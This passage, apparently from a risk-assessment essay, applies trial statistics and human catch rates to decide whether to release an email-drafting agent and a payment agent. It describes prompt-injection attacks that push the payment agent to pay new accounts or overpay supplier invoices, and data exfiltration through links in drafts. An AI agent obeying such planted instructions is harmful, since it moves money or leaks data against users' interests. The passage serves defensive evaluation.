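| Harmful actions tolerated a year | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Assumed catch rate (h) | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Highest permitted s | 0.67% | 0.0053% | 0.53% |
| Successes in independent trials | 2 in 1,000 | 0 in 1,000 | 0 in 1,000 |
| Upper bound on s | 0.63% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
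| Decision | Release | Do not release | Release in stages |

The drafting agent passes even though it failed two trials, because a bad draft usually does limited damage and the company tolerates more of them. The assumed catch rate is slightly below the 28% of silent defects that people fixed in their first three tasks in the code review study, though the comparison is loose. The assumption affects the decision here. If users caught nothing, the permitted s would be 0.5% and the agent would fail. About 260 further trials without a successful manipulation would bring the upper bound on s down to 0.5%, and the decision would then no longer depend on whether anyone reads the drafts. Running those trials may well take less work than measuring how carefully users read.

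The payment agent did better in testing but still falls far short of what it needs. The 5% catch rate comes from long sessions in Anthropic's test, because a clerk may approve dozens of invoices in a row. With an s of 0.3%, the agent could make 57 wrongful payments a year. Proving that it meets its limit would take about 57,000 clean trials. A payment is easier to understand than a shell command, so clerks may catch more than 5%. But even if they caught 90%, the company would need about 6,000 clean trials, six times as many as it has.

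The company therefore lets the agent pay only accounts that an employee has confirmed by telephone. Ordinary software enforces this list and a monthly limit on payments, and the agent can't change either. An outside attacker can no longer get the agent to pay a new account. An approved supplier could still plant instructions to overpay its own invoice, and the table assumes that one attempt in a hundred does this. The 1,000 trials need to include enough attacks that appear to come from suppliers to justify the bound for such attacks. If the trials justify that bound, the expected number of wrongful payments is at most 0.57 a year. The company starts with a few customers and a low monthly limit because it has only guessed how many attempts will come from approved suppliers.

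Neither decision is permanent. Zhao and colleagues treat a major new software version, or a move to a different environment, as a change in the failure rate that needs a fresh assessment. For both agents, the company should reconsider after any of these events:

- The model changes, including any older model that answers some requests in its place.
- Someone alters the filter, the automated reviewer or the sandbox.
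- A researcher publishes an attack that defeats the same safeguards, or the company's continuing tests produce a new success.
- Attempts rise well above the assumed number.
- A new measurement puts the catch rate below the assumed one, or the agent's everyday work improves so much that people may be watching it less.

The company should also reopen the decision on the drafting agent if the agent becomes able to send messages, or if drafts start to load outside images or links, which an attacker could use to extract data before the user presses "send". It should reopen the decision on the payment agent if the monthly limit rises, if there is a new way to add accounts, or if the agent makes even one wrongful payment. One wrongful payment in a year would not prove that the agent exceeds its limit, but the company needs to know whether the attacker found a method that others can repeat.
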